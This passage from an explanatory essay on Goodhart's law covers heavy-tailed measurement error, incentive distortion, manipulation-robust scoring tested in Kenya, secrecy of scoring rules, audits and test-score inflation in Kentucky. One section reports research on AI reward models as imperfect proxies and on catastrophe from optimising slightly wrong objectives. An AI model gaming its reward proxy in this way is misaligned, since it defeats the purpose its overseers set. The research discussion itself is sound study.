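| Top 5% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Top 1% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

Normally distributed errors are so rarely large that a very high score is still good evidence of high benefit. Picking fewer people therefore keeps helping, though by less each time.

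Large errors are more common when errors are exponential. Once the cut-off is above 1, nobody can pass without an error in their favour. Each further rise then reduces everyone's chance of passing by the same proportion, however much good they do, so the group that passes gets smaller but the mix of people in it stays the same.

Power-law errors have a much heavier tail, so huge errors are rare but still common enough to matter. In the table, the chance of an error larger than *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*³. To reach a score of 2, the most helpful resident needs an error of 1 and the least helpful needs an error of 2, so the most helpful is eight times as likely to reach it. To reach a score of 10, they need errors of 9 and 10, and the most helpful is only 1.4 times as likely to succeed. Almost everybody with an extreme score has it because of a huge error, so the winners are little more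 helpful than a random group.

A council that had only tried picking the top quarter would have judged the power-law score the best of the three. A validity test that reports a correlation can't distinguish the three scores either.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, picking no smaller a share of candidates than √(1/*ρ*² − 1), where *ρ* is the correlation between score and benefit. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest share is about half. With 0.99, it is about 14 per cent, and picking the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The rule suits small errors and can be far too strict for larger ones. Following it would rule out any selection in the table's example, where picking the top quarter clearly helps. The rule is still a useful warning that even a very high correlation doesn't make extreme selection safe.

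A heavy tail can also help if it is in the benefit. Some residents may do hundreds of times more good than others, such as by paying for a new clinic. When extreme benefits are more common than extreme errors, the highest scores almost always belong to people who did a great deal of good. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the score then becomes an excellent guide to benefit among the very top scorers.

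These results assume that errors are unrelated to benefit, which is doubtful when people cheat, because inventing good deeds leaves less time for doing them. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, solve a case in which the largest errors tend to go with the least benefit. As the cut-off rises, the average benefit of the people selected falls towards zero, which is worse than picking at random. In one version, doubling an already high cut-off reduces their average benefit to about a quarter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also prove that selection can, in theory, do unlimited harm when the most harmful options have the heaviest tail of errors, even if the errors average out to zero at every level of benefit.

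We rarely know how heavy the tail of errors is in practice. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that selection on a score with sufficiently heavy-tailed errors brings the benefit back to the unselected average, whereas with light-tailed errors the benefit can keep growing. They also tested two reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training as a stand-in for human approval, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. That is reassuring, but their proof that the benefit can keep growing requires errors to be independent of true quality, and they point out that this is probably not the case.

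Large errors can also arise because a system changes the people it measures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose user gradually comes to like whatever it has already shown them. They tried 100,000 settings of the algorithm and scored each with a measure that underestimated this effect. Across the settings, the measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. But the setting that scored highest on the measure (61,099 points) gave the user only 986 points of actual satisfaction, while another setting would have given 56,539. The simulation is very simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang present it as suggestive rather than strong evidence about real platforms.

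Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can predict when further optimisation of a general-purpose AI system will start to do harm, because nobody can write down the true goal and compare it with the proxy. They therefore want a limit on optimisation. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that, under certain conditions, extremely capable AI systems that pursue a fixed but slightly wrong objective cause catastrophes, and that the right limit on capability avoids them and still produces something valuable.

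The council is in a better position, because it can interview the people its top scorers say they helped. If the average benefit stops rising with the score, the council can stop tightening the cut-off. But it can't learn from this year's interviews what would happen at scores nobody has reached yet.

### How rewards draw effort away from what nobody measures

So far, the council has only been choosing among people as they are. Rewards also change what people do, and can make their behaviour worse even when every entry is true.

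In the care home example, the manager can count the residents a carer washes but can't prove how well she calms them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides limited effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. They assume people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, because some work is pleasant.

On a fixed wage, the carer has no financial reason to favour either task, so she can divide her time as the manager asks. Once washing earns a bonus, every hour she spends calming residents costs her money. If both tasks are equally tiring, she will move all her time to washing. When the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract therefore pays a fixed wage and no bonus. This holds even if the measure is accurate and the worker doesn't mind taking financial risks.

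Most cases are less extreme, because the tasks compete only partly for the same effort. If the measure is exact, the formula that Holmstrom and Milgrom derive reduces to

Best bonus = *B*₁ − *kB*₂

Here *B*₁ is the value of a little more of the measured task, *B*₂ is the value of a little more of the unmeasured one, and *k* is how much of the unmeasured task the worker gives up for each extra unit of the measured one.

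Suppose washing is worth 1 per unit and calming is worth 3. If each extra unit of washing displaces 0.2 units of calming, the best bonus is 0.4. If it displaces 0.5 units, the formula gives −0.5, so the manager shouldn't reward washing at all. But the tasks might support each other, perhaps because carers get to know residents while washing them. If each extra unit of washing brought 0.2 more units of calming, the best bonus would be 1.6. To predict a bonus's effect, a manager therefore needs to know what the logged work displaces.

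Some evidence suggests that firms behave as this theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on makers of electronic components, which were more likely to employ their own sales staff than to use independent agents when they found it hard to measure each person's sales. They also cite fast-food chains, where franchise owners kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives tied to sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that owners already have a reason to look after the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure, while a salaried manager with a sales bonus might neglect it. Other differences between owners and managers could also explain the pattern.

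*Misaligned Agents* (2026), which studies how managers divide resources, warns that stronger incentives on a poorly measured activity would lead to more gaming and worse decisions. Rewarding a poor measure of the neglected task too, though an obvious response, could therefore make decisions worse.

### How much harm a stronger reward can do

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) distinguishes between the risk and the distortion in a performance measure. Risk is the random error in the measure, and distortion is the gap between the actions that raise the measure and the actions that are valuable. A more accurate log reduces risk but not distortion.

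To see how distortion works, suppose a volunteer can drive neighbours to appointments, worth 3 per unit of effort, or keep them company, worth 4. The app gives 3 points per unit of driving and none for company. The burden on the volunteer is half the sum of the squares of the two efforts, so each extra unit of either activity is harder than the last.

In the best arrangement, the volunteer puts 3 units into driving and 4 into company. That is worth 9 + 16 = 25 and costs 12.5, so the net value is 12.5. But a volunteer who responds only to the reward puts nothing into company. At a reward of 1 per point, they put 3 units into driving, which is worth 9 and costs 4.5. The net value is then 4.5, the highest any reward rate can produce.

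If the council doubles the rate, the volunteer doubles the driving to 6 units. The driving produces 18 in benefit but takes 18 in effort, so its net value is zero. The points total has doubled, every trip is real, and the neighbours get more lifts than before, but the last few trips exhaust the volunteer more than they help anybody.

The possibility of padding the log makes matters worse. Suppose the volunteer can also invent trips, which are worth nothing but earn 4 points per unit of effort:

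| Reward per point | Net value without padding | Net value with padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 4.5 | −3.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −32 |

With padding, the best rate falls from 1 to 0.36, and even at that rate the scheme achieves only about an eighth of the possible 12.5. A rate of 1, which was best when volunteers were honest, now does more harm than good because volunteers spend more effort inventing trips than driving.

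A validity test run before the scheme could easily miss the distortion. At that point, the residents who drove their neighbours most may also have kept them company most, because they were kind. The number of trips would then have been a good guide to how much they helped overall. Once the council pays for trips, people make more trips, but they have no new reason to keep anyone company.

In this example a weak reward always does some good, whereas in Holmstrom and Milgrom's extreme case any bonus does harm, because the models differ in what people do without a reward. Baker's volunteer does nothing until the reward begins, so the reward displaces nothing, but the carer was already calming residents and the bonus gave her a reason to stop. Rewarding part of what people already do willingly therefore needs more caution than paying for something new.

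### Behaving badly to get a better offer

A careful organiser may offer larger rewards to people who need more persuading than to people with the best record, because paying people for what they would have done anyway wastes money. Well-behaved people then have a reason to hide how well they would behave without the money.

*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) studies a government that pays people to make greener choices and adjusts the payment to each person's apparent preferences. In a simulation based on data about how Londoners travel, the government offers 90p a trip for cycling to people who prefer to drive, 10p to those who prefer public transport and nothing to those who already lean towards cycling.

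If the government accepted whatever travellers told it about themselves, a keen cyclist could claim to be a motorist, carry on cycling and collect 90p a trip. Much of the earlier research on this kind of manipulation made a similar assumption and concluded that personalised schemes were very vulnerable. In Araldo and colleagues' scheme, the government infers preferences from recorded trips, so the cyclist has to travel like a motorist to get the motorist's offer and is worse off on each trip they would rather have cycled. In the simulation, these losses outweighed the gain, so honest cyclists ended up better off than those who pretended to be motorists.

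The government may even benefit from personalising less accurately, because this can discourage manipulation. The harder it is to tell cyclists from motorists by their trips, the less a cyclist can change the government's guess by driving.

Real schemes may be less safe. The mathematical guarantee covers only a limited number of trips at the start, since a longer false record can be more convincing. The model also assumes that a manipulator keeps up the same act throughout, but a real cyclist might drive for a fortnight and then go back to the bicycle. Suppose each drive costs her £2 in fuel and annoyance. Ten drives cost £20, which she recovers after 23 bicycle trips at 90p each. She loses money if the government notices within 20 trips that she has returned to cycling, but comes out ahead if it classifies each person only once.

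The same incentive exists wherever a scheme rewards improvement. If an insurer pays for steps above a member's average in the first week, a member can lower that average by walking less that week. Someone looking for suspiciously high scores would miss this, because the gaming lowers the early scores. Such gaming can also do harm, since the cyclist who poses as a motorist actually drives.

### What a reward does to honest people

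Even if nobody exaggerates, a reward can change what a good deed reveals about the person who does it. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole model people who help others because they care about the cause, want the reward, and want to look generous and not greedy. A reward strengthens the second motive but can weaken the third, because onlookers can no longer be sure why someone helped.

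Suppose 20 of a street's 100 residents are generous, and only they help their neighbours. Anyone who sees a resident helping can conclude that the resident is generous. Then the council starts rewarding helpers with a bus pass, and 40 others begin to help as well. Now only one helper in three is generous. Some of the original 20 may have enjoyed being known for their generosity, and they have less reason to continue. Total help falls if the reward puts off more people than it attracts.

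This can happen with small rewards. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that students going door to door for charity collected less when offered 1 per cent of the takings than when offered nothing. Bénabou and Tirole's explanation also implies that a reward should work better when nobody is watching. In *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (2009), Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier found that payment increased people's efforts for charity in private but had little effect in public.

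Whether the measure has failed depends on what it is meant to measure. If the council wants to know how much help neighbours receive, the 40 new helpers count as a success and the log records them correctly. If a charity uses the same log to find trustworthy people to look after children, the log has become much less useful, although every entry is true.

People can also come to value the score itself. Accounting researchers use the term *surrogation* for treating a measure as if it were the thing it stands for. Someone who took up walking for their health may skip a swim because their watch won't count it, then pace around the kitchen late at night to reach 10,000 steps. A person who shakes a phone to add steps knows that it isn't exercise, but the walker may sincerely believe that reaching 10,000 steps made the day healthier than the swim would have.

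In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler had participants act as managers carrying out a strategy. Those whose pay depended on a single measure of the strategy were more likely to confuse the measure with the strategy than those whose pay depended on several. A number that someone sees on their wrist all day could have a similar effect, even without a reward.

Surrogation could also undermine the tests of a measure. If residents start to judge how helpful they are by their score in the app, their survey answers about it will match the scores more closely. The council might take this as evidence that the measure had become more valid, when the survey had become less independent of it. Surveying the people who receive the help would avoid this problem, as long as they can't see the scores.

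### When a rewarded measure should hold up

A measure is least likely to fail when the easiest way to raise the score is to do what it is meant to measure. Most people can walk an extra thousand steps more easily than they can build a machine to fake them, at least while the reward is small. As the reward grows, building the machine becomes more attractive, because people only have to build it once but would have to walk every day. A designer can respond by giving less weight to whatever is easiest to fake.

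It also helps if the measure covers everything important, even if it gives the wrong weight to each part. In the volunteer example, driving was worth 3 and company was worth 4. If the app gave 3 points for each, the best reward rate would yield a net value of 12.25 out of a possible 12.5, compared with 4.5 when company earned nothing. Leaving company out did far more damage than somewhat undervaluing it. But activities like keeping someone company are often missing from the log because nobody can record them reliably.

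When a measure has to leave out something important, rewarding the measured activity is safer if the unmeasured one happens alongside it than if the two compete for time. For example, paying a carer for each visit to a lonely resident might be fairly safe if the conversation happens during the visit. It would be riskier if the carer could earn more by cutting conversations short to fit in more visits.

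Huge errors do less damage to a scheme that rewards everyone who passes a modest threshold than to one that rewards only the top few. In the table of errors, picking the top quarter helped in all three columns, and the results diverged only as the council became more selective. People just below the threshold may still game the measure, but nobody gains by logging sixty deeds a week when far fewer would pass.

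Even when some distortion is unavoidable, a moderate reward may do more good than none. In Baker's model without padding, half of the best reward rate still achieves three-quarters of the best result, while twice the best rate achieves nothing. A council that is unsure of the right rate therefore loses less by setting it too low by some factor than by setting it too high by the same factor. A low rate would not have protected residents in the care home, where even a small bonus for washing could have drawn the carer away from those who were frightened.

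## Designing the measure and its rewards to resist gaming

How much each recorded behaviour counts towards a reward should depend partly on how easily people can fake that behaviour. A member of a fitness scheme can fake thousands of steps by attaching a step counter to a ceiling fan, but would find it much harder to fake a treadmill test at a clinic.

### Less weight on what is cheap to fake

The *manipulation cost* of a behaviour is what it costs a person to move the record away from its natural level, meaning the level it would have if nothing depended on it. Models usually assume that this cost rises with the square of the change, so faking 2,000 steps is four times as much trouble as faking 1,000. If the cost is half of *c* times the square of the change, people gain most by faking until

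Recorded behaviour = natural behaviour + weight/*c*

where the weight is how much the reward rises with each recorded unit. Doubling the weight doubles the faking, and doubling *c* halves it.

Suppose an insurer wants each member's discount to match how active they naturally are, but can only see their step count. Natural step counts have a variance of 1, in suitable units, and would give exactly the right discount if nobody faked. Half of the members own a cradle that rocks their phone to fake steps, which gives them a *c* of 1. The other half cannot fake steps. Cradle owners are no more or less active than anyone else.

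If the insurer puts a weight of 1 on the step count, each cradle owner adds 1 unit. The insurer can lower every discount by 0.5, the average amount faked, but it can't tell who owns a cradle, so owners get 0.5 too much and everyone else gets 0.5 too little. The mean squared error is 0.25.

At a weight of 0.77, owners add only 0.77 units, and each unit is worth less. After the insurer adjusts for the average, owners get about 0.3 too much and the others about 0.3 too little. The lower weight also creates a new error, because very active members no longer get enough credit and inactive members get too much. The total is still smaller:

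| Weight on steps | Error from faking | Error from giving steps too little weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Faking reduces accuracy here only because some members can do it and others can't. If everybody owned a cradle, the insurer could subtract the same amount from every step count and get every discount right.

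### Why the best weight looks too low

An insurer that sets the weight at 0.77 and then studies its new data will find that 0.87 would have fitted better, given the faking that has already happened. But raising the weight to 0.87 will lead cradle owners to fake more, and the error will rise to 0.16. If the insurer keeps re-estimating the weight from the latest data, a common practice called retraining, the weight settles at about 0.85 and the error at 0.15.

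Frankel and Kartik (2019) prove in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that this holds generally in models of this kind. The most accurate weight is lower than any positive weight at which retraining settles, so the organiser has to commit to a lower weight than the one that best fits the data. At the settled weight, the rule already fits the data as well as it can, so reducing the weight slightly barely worsens the fit but reduces faking straight away.

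In the insurer's case this gains little over retraining. When the ability to fake is unrelated to natural behaviour, the best weight is never less than about 79 per cent of the settled one. The gain can be far larger if the least active members are the best at faking. In an extreme case that Frankel and Kartik describe, retraining is hardly better than giving everyone the same discount, while the best weight gives almost perfect accuracy. Faking then narrows the differences between step counts, so the best weight can be above 1, though still below the settled one.

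Committing to a lower weight is hard for an organisation with competitors. A bank that ignores part of what credit records show will lose out to banks that use all of it, and borrowers will keep manipulating their records for the other banks anyway. A government department or a dominant search engine can commit more easily.

The advice also assumes that the organiser wants only an accurate estimate of natural behaviour. A college with an admissions test might also value the ability to prepare for tests, because that ability could help students later. If manipulation is as easy as in the insurer's example, and the ability to prepare makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the college wants to know, the college should give the test more weight than retraining would. An organiser that values the behaviour itself also has a reason to raise the weight.

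### Testing the idea in Kenya

An organiser who measures several behaviours can move weight from those that are easy to fake to those that are hard to fake. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) first simulated a case with three behaviours, where the best predictor was also the easiest to fake. Ordinary regression put nearly all the weight on that predictor, and the squared error rose from 0.25 on the original data to about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining made the rule swing between heavy and light weight on that behaviour, and after a thousand rounds the error was still alternating between about 1,100 and 8,400.

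A rule that took the manipulation costs into account had an error of 6.9. Giving everyone the same amount, without using the data, would have produced an error of about 10, so this rule recovered only part of the information. The other rules did far worse than ignoring the data.

The researchers then tested the method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, after registering the design with the American Economic Association's trial registry. Their app imitated those of Kenyan lenders that base loan sizes on how people use their phones. About 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time. The lenders had reason to worry about gaming, because one fraudster had spent months using 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions, then took $30,000 in a day.

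In some weeks participants earned the same whatever they did, so the app recorded their natural behaviour. In other weeks it offered each person a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers estimated manipulation costs from how much each behaviour changed in response. These are the changes that the estimated costs imply for a typical participant:

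| Behaviour | Extra per week for each US cent of reward |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | 29 |
| Texts received | 27 |
| Calls made | 2 |
| Calls received | 0.9 |
| Different people who send a text | 0.2 |

Complex behaviours were harder to fake than simple ones. Participants could easily send more texts, but it was harder to change how much their daily number of texts varied. Paying for one behaviour could also affect another. When the app rewarded missed incoming calls, people sent more texts, perhaps asking friends to ring them.

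In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. It used either a standard rule, fitted to natural behaviour, or a robust rule that also allowed for the effort and expense of manipulating behaviour. The standard rule for income rewarded people for making calls and receiving texts, and penalised them for sending texts. The robust rule ignored received texts and cut the penalty on sent texts by almost three-quarters, but kept most of the weight on calls. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the exact payment for each behaviour and a calculator for their earnings.

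Across all the characteristics that the app tried to guess, the typical error in what it paid people was:

| | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule made it 23 per cent less accurate. When the robust rule was disclosed, it was 9.3 per cent less accurate than the secret standard rule, and about 11 per cent less accurate than when it was secret. The difference between the two disclosed rules was statistically significant overall, but not for income alone.

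The 23 per cent figure is uncertain because many participants had already earned money for the behaviours used in the final rules, and this may have taught them how to change those behaviours. In the online appendix to their article, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) repeat the comparison without those participants. The standard rule's error was then $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed, so disclosure did no visible harm, although the figure for the secret rule is imprecise. The disclosed robust rule still did better, with an error of $4.11. The evidence that a robust rule helps after disclosure is therefore stronger than the evidence that disclosure itself causes a 23 per cent loss.

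Even without gaming, the phone data also explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in income. The experiment shows how to protect a signal from gaming, but a lender would still have to establish that its own signal was informative enough to be worth protecting.

### Applying the method elsewhere

Leaving out every behaviour that is easy to fake sometimes reduced accuracy in simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, because some of those behaviours were also among the best predictors. Average battery level, for example, was informative but easy to change. In simulations based on the Kenyan estimates, retraining nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

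Estimating costs by experiment is expensive, so the researchers also asked 171 people, mostly American online workers, to predict how much Kenyans would change their phone use for a given payment. The guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, a rule built on the guesses captured most of the predicted benefit for income, though it gave none for intelligence. One respondent also described a loophole that a designer could easily miss, saying that if the app paid for every second of a call, they would ring a friend and leave the line open all day.

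Rough estimates may be good enough because the method mainly has to avoid rules that are easy to exploit. The researchers' model predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, far above the actual $4.64, but it still ranked the two disclosed rules correctly.

### Rewarding improvement instead of gaming

The robust rule treats every response to a reward as noise, but a town council that rewards good deeds wants people to respond by helping more. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan worked out when a score can be designed so that honest effort is the best way to raise it.

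Suppose the council's app records both the trips that residents log and the thank-you messages that neighbours send them. An hour of effort produces the following:

| How a resident spends the hour | Trips logged | Thank-you messages |
|---|---|---|
| Helping neighbours | 2 | 2 |
| Inventing trips | 3 | 0 |
| Pestering people for thanks | 0 | 3 |

If the council pays only for trips, inventing trips earns more than helping, and if it pays only for messages, pestering earns more than helping. But if it pays £1 for each trip and £1 for each message, an hour of helping earns £4 and an hour of either kind of gaming earns £3. Paying for both measures can therefore encourage honest work when the same work raises both, even if each measure is easier to game than to raise honestly.

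Dividing the reward between two measures stops working if faking becomes easy enough. If someone could fake five trips or five messages in an hour, faking would earn more than helping however the council divided the reward. It also fails if one trick raises both measures. For example, a resident could invent a trip and send the thanks for it from a second account.

The general condition is that people must have no easier way to produce an equally good record. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if some score that never penalises a better record can encourage a given kind of effort, a simple weighted sum can too. When the condition fails, the council needs different evidence, because a more complicated formula won't help.

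To apply the condition, the council has to know which activities do good, and a correlation can't establish that. In Kenya, high earners made more calls, but nobody becomes a high earner by making calls, so paying for calls encouraged pure gaming. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt, in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020), prove that designing a score to encourage improvement requires solving a problem of cause and effect.

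An experiment like the one in Kenya shows how much a reward changes a behaviour, but not whether the change does any good. An insurer could learn both by offering payments for steps to a random half of its members and then testing everyone's fitness, without tying any payment to the results. If the paid members record 1,500 more steps a day than the others but are no fitter, the insurer should reward something else.

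### Keeping the rule secret

Organisations often try to prevent gaming by hiding how they calculate a score. Secrecy made gaming difficult in the Kenyan experiment. When participants didn't know the rule, only 38 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the app rewarded, compared with 75 per cent when they did.

Those participants had only weeks to work out the rules and only a few dollars to gain. When people have more time or more money at stake, they share what they learn. Uber drivers used online forums to find ways round the company's system for managing them, and Uber had to keep closing the loopholes. Secrecy can also fail suddenly, as it did for the Kenyan lender.

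Secrecy has drawbacks even when it works. People can't improve in the ways an organiser wants if they don't know what those are, and they can't point out mistakes in a calculation they have never seen. European data protection law also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of some automated decisions.

The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that organisations use the threat of gaming too freely as an excuse for secrecy. They say that disclosure causes serious gaming only under four conditions:

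1. The score is a loose enough proxy to leave room for gaming.
2. The disclosed information concerns something that people can change.
3. Changing it costs them less than they gain.
4. The change raises their score without making them more deserving of it.

A lender can safely disclose that it considers age, because applicants can't change their age. It can also disclose that it rewards people for repaying on time, since someone who starts paying on time probably becomes a better borrower. It has more reason to hide that it checks card balances on the last day of the month, because applicants could pay off their cards the day before and borrow again the day after.

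Cofone and Strandburg also point out that an organisation may have its own reasons for secrecy, such as hiding a biased or careless measure. They therefore propose that it publish its error rates, which don't help applicants game the measure. If the errors fall much more heavily on one group, or are mostly of one kind, the organisation would have to justify keeping the rest secret.

The case for secrecy is stronger in tax audits and airport security, where a few well-informed people can do a lot of damage. A study of Colombia found that after local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for a welfare programme, the resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. Cofone and Strandburg accept that the danger is sometimes real, and suggest showing the sensitive details to an auditor instead of the public. An auditor can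 detect bias, but applicants still won't know how to improve or whether the organisation has their details right.

An organisation that predicts heavy gaming can also test its prediction by showing the rule to a random sample of people and comparing their results with everyone else's, as the researchers did in Kenya. Disclosing the rule may even make a score more accurate. Cofone and Strandburg cite a theoretical study by Qiaochu Wang and colleagues in which it sometimes did, even though gaming took little effort. This can happen when the people an organisation is looking for find it easiest to raise their scores.

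Another option is to tell people which behaviours might earn a reward, then choose at random which ones do. Frankel and Kartik cite work by Florian Ederer and colleagues on how such random rewards can reduce gaming and improve effort. In the model of Björkegren and colleagues, uncertainty about the rule reduces gaming by people who dislike risk, but not by people who care only about their average payment. It also makes the scheme less attractive to honest people who dislike risk.

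### Random audits

An organiser can check a random sample of entries and punish people for false ones. Suppose an invented trip earns a resident £2, and a resident who is caught loses that money and a £50 bus pass. Cheating loses money on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds one in 26. If the trip earns £10, the chance has to exceed one in six. Bigger rewards therefore require more checks or harsher penalties.

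Audits also lead the council to punish honest people, for example when a neighbour has forgotten a lift. If few entries are false, the honest people punished can outnumber the cheats caught, just as mistaken flags outnumbered correct ones when the employer screened for distress. A harsh penalty would then be hard to defend, and a mild one might not deter anyone. The council could reduce these mistakes by checking again before it punishes anyone, but that makes each audit more expensive.

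Audits are good at catching invented deeds, because a neighbour can confirm whether a trip took place. They are poor at catching real deeds that made no difference, because the neighbour can seldom prove what would have happened without the trip.

### More measures and human judgement

Adding a measure helps when honest work raises it and existing tricks don't, as with the thank-you messages. Otherwise it may give people another number to manipulate. For example, it is much easier to deny owning a television than to give one up. After a census in Indonesia asked about flat-screen televisions, people understated their ownership by 16 per cent on a later survey, apparently to look poorer.

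Extra measures can also make cheating harder to detect. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan study, cites a finding by Paul Niehaus and colleagues about poverty programmes run by corruptible officials. Using more indicators of poverty can send more of the money to the wrong people, because eligibility becomes harder to verify and officials have more room to bend the rules.

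Managers and neighbours can judge work that no log records, but gathering their opinions takes time. They also have favourites and may stand to gain from the result, as the officials in Colombia probably did. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues showed that rewards can make honesty the best strategy for people reporting on their peers, and used such reports to estimate people's ability as entrepreneurs. But the organiser has to collect new reports for every decision, whereas a phone keeps recording at almost no cost.

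Human judgement is probably most useful where the record is weakest. In the care home, a manager could rely on the log for the number of residents washed and use the time saved to find out how well carers calm frightened residents.

### Smaller rewards

Making a score less valuable to people reduces their incentive to fake it. If each point of discount mattered half as much to the insurer's members, they would have less reason to distort their step data, so the best weight on steps would rise from 0.77 to about 0.91, and the error would fall from 0.14 to 0.05. But smaller rewards also give people less reason to improve, so, as in Baker's model, some reward may still be better than none.

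Cutting a reward may not stop the gaming it has already caused. Someone who bought a phone cradle to get a discount of £100 a year may keep using it after the discount falls to £5, because using it costs almost nothing. Starting with a small reward and raising it gradually is safer than starting high and cutting it after people have learned to cheat.

### When faking is easier for some people

Gaming moves rewards from people who can't or won't do it to people who do. In Kenya, participants who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9 per cent easier to change their recorded behaviour. Other differences mattered more, and a participant at the 90th percentile for ease found it twice as easy as one at the 10th.

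If everyone can fake equally well, the score may stay accurate, but people waste effort on faking. Suppose all the insurer's members own cradles and the weight is 1. Each member fakes 1 unit, the insurer subtracts 1, and every discount is correct. But each member has spent effort worth 0.5 to get the discount they would have had if nobody faked, and anyone who refuses to fake gets 1 less than they deserve.

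Defending against gaming can also harm honest people. Suppose an insurer wants to reward members who really walk 7,000 steps a day, but discovers that many can fake another 1,000, so it raises the threshold to 8,000. A member who walks 7,500 steps now has to fake 500 or go without a discount she has earned. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, shows that an institution can make its decisions more accurate in this way by burdening people who deserve to pass. The burden is greatest for groups that find it harder to raise their scores.

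A rule designed only for accuracy can add to the unfairness. If a lender finds that people who are good with technology repay more reliably, the method of Björkegren and colleagues tends to put more weight on behaviours that are easy to fake, because the people who fake them are more likely to repay. The lender's predictions improve on average, but a reliable borrower who isn't good with phones gets a smaller loan than an equally reliable one who is.

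To find this problem, an organiser has to compare people who are equally deserving but differ in how easily they can fake. In the original example, half of the members own cradles. If only one of two equally active members owns a cradle, their discounts differ by 1 unit at a weight of 1 and by about 0.6 at a weight of 0.77. Cutting the weight to 0.5 would reduce the gap to 0.25 but nearly double the overall error, from 0.14 to 0.27. An insurer that wants to treat equally active members alike might reasonably choose a weight below the most accurate one.

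## Checking whether a measure in use is being gamed

Even a measure designed to resist gaming needs checking once rewards depend on it. A chapter of the handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) argues that evidence gathered when little depends on a test is not enough to justify using that test to hold schools to account.

Gaming often leaves traces, which researchers have found in school marks, welfare records, pollution readings and hospital statistics. Most of these traces could also have an innocent explanation, which an investigator has to rule out before accusing anyone.

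### A rewarded measure that rises alone

An *audit measure* is a second, unrewarded measure of the same target. It should rise along with the rewarded measure if people are improving, but stay roughly where it was if they are only gaming the rewarded measure.

In 1992 Kentucky introduced a school test called KIRIS and promised teachers money for better results. Pupils also sat the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carried no rewards. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test but fell slightly on the national one, according to Education Week (2008). Daniel Koretz, who had investigated Kentucky's gains with Sheila Barron in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, called the state-test gains "bogus".

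Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed Kentucky teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. The teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

Scores on two tests can also diverge because the tests cover different things. Suppose fractions make up 30 per cent of a state test and 10 per cent of a national one, and pupils get 20 percentage points better at fractions. The state score rises by 6 points and the national score by 2, although all of the learning is real. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, therefore consider a simple comparison useful only when the gap is very large. Otherwise an investigator has to find out which skills improved and whether those improvements justify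 what people conclude from the score. Kentucky's reading results are fairly strong evidence even by this standard, because scores on the two tests moved in opposite directions.

Most gaps are smaller. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) cite a comparison of 26 states in which results on state tests outpaced those on the national test by an average of 0.08 standard deviations between 2003 and 2005. That difference would move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. Teaching to the test could produce a gap of this size, but so could differences in content between the tests.

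An audit measure can also mislead if the mix of people tested changes. Kentucky's scores on the national reading test had risen by 1998, but the share of pupils excluded from the test had risen from 4 to 10 per cent, according to an account from the Hoover Institution. If the extra 6 per cent would have scored 1.5 standard deviations below average, excluding them would raise the state's average by about 0.1 standard deviations even if no one read better.

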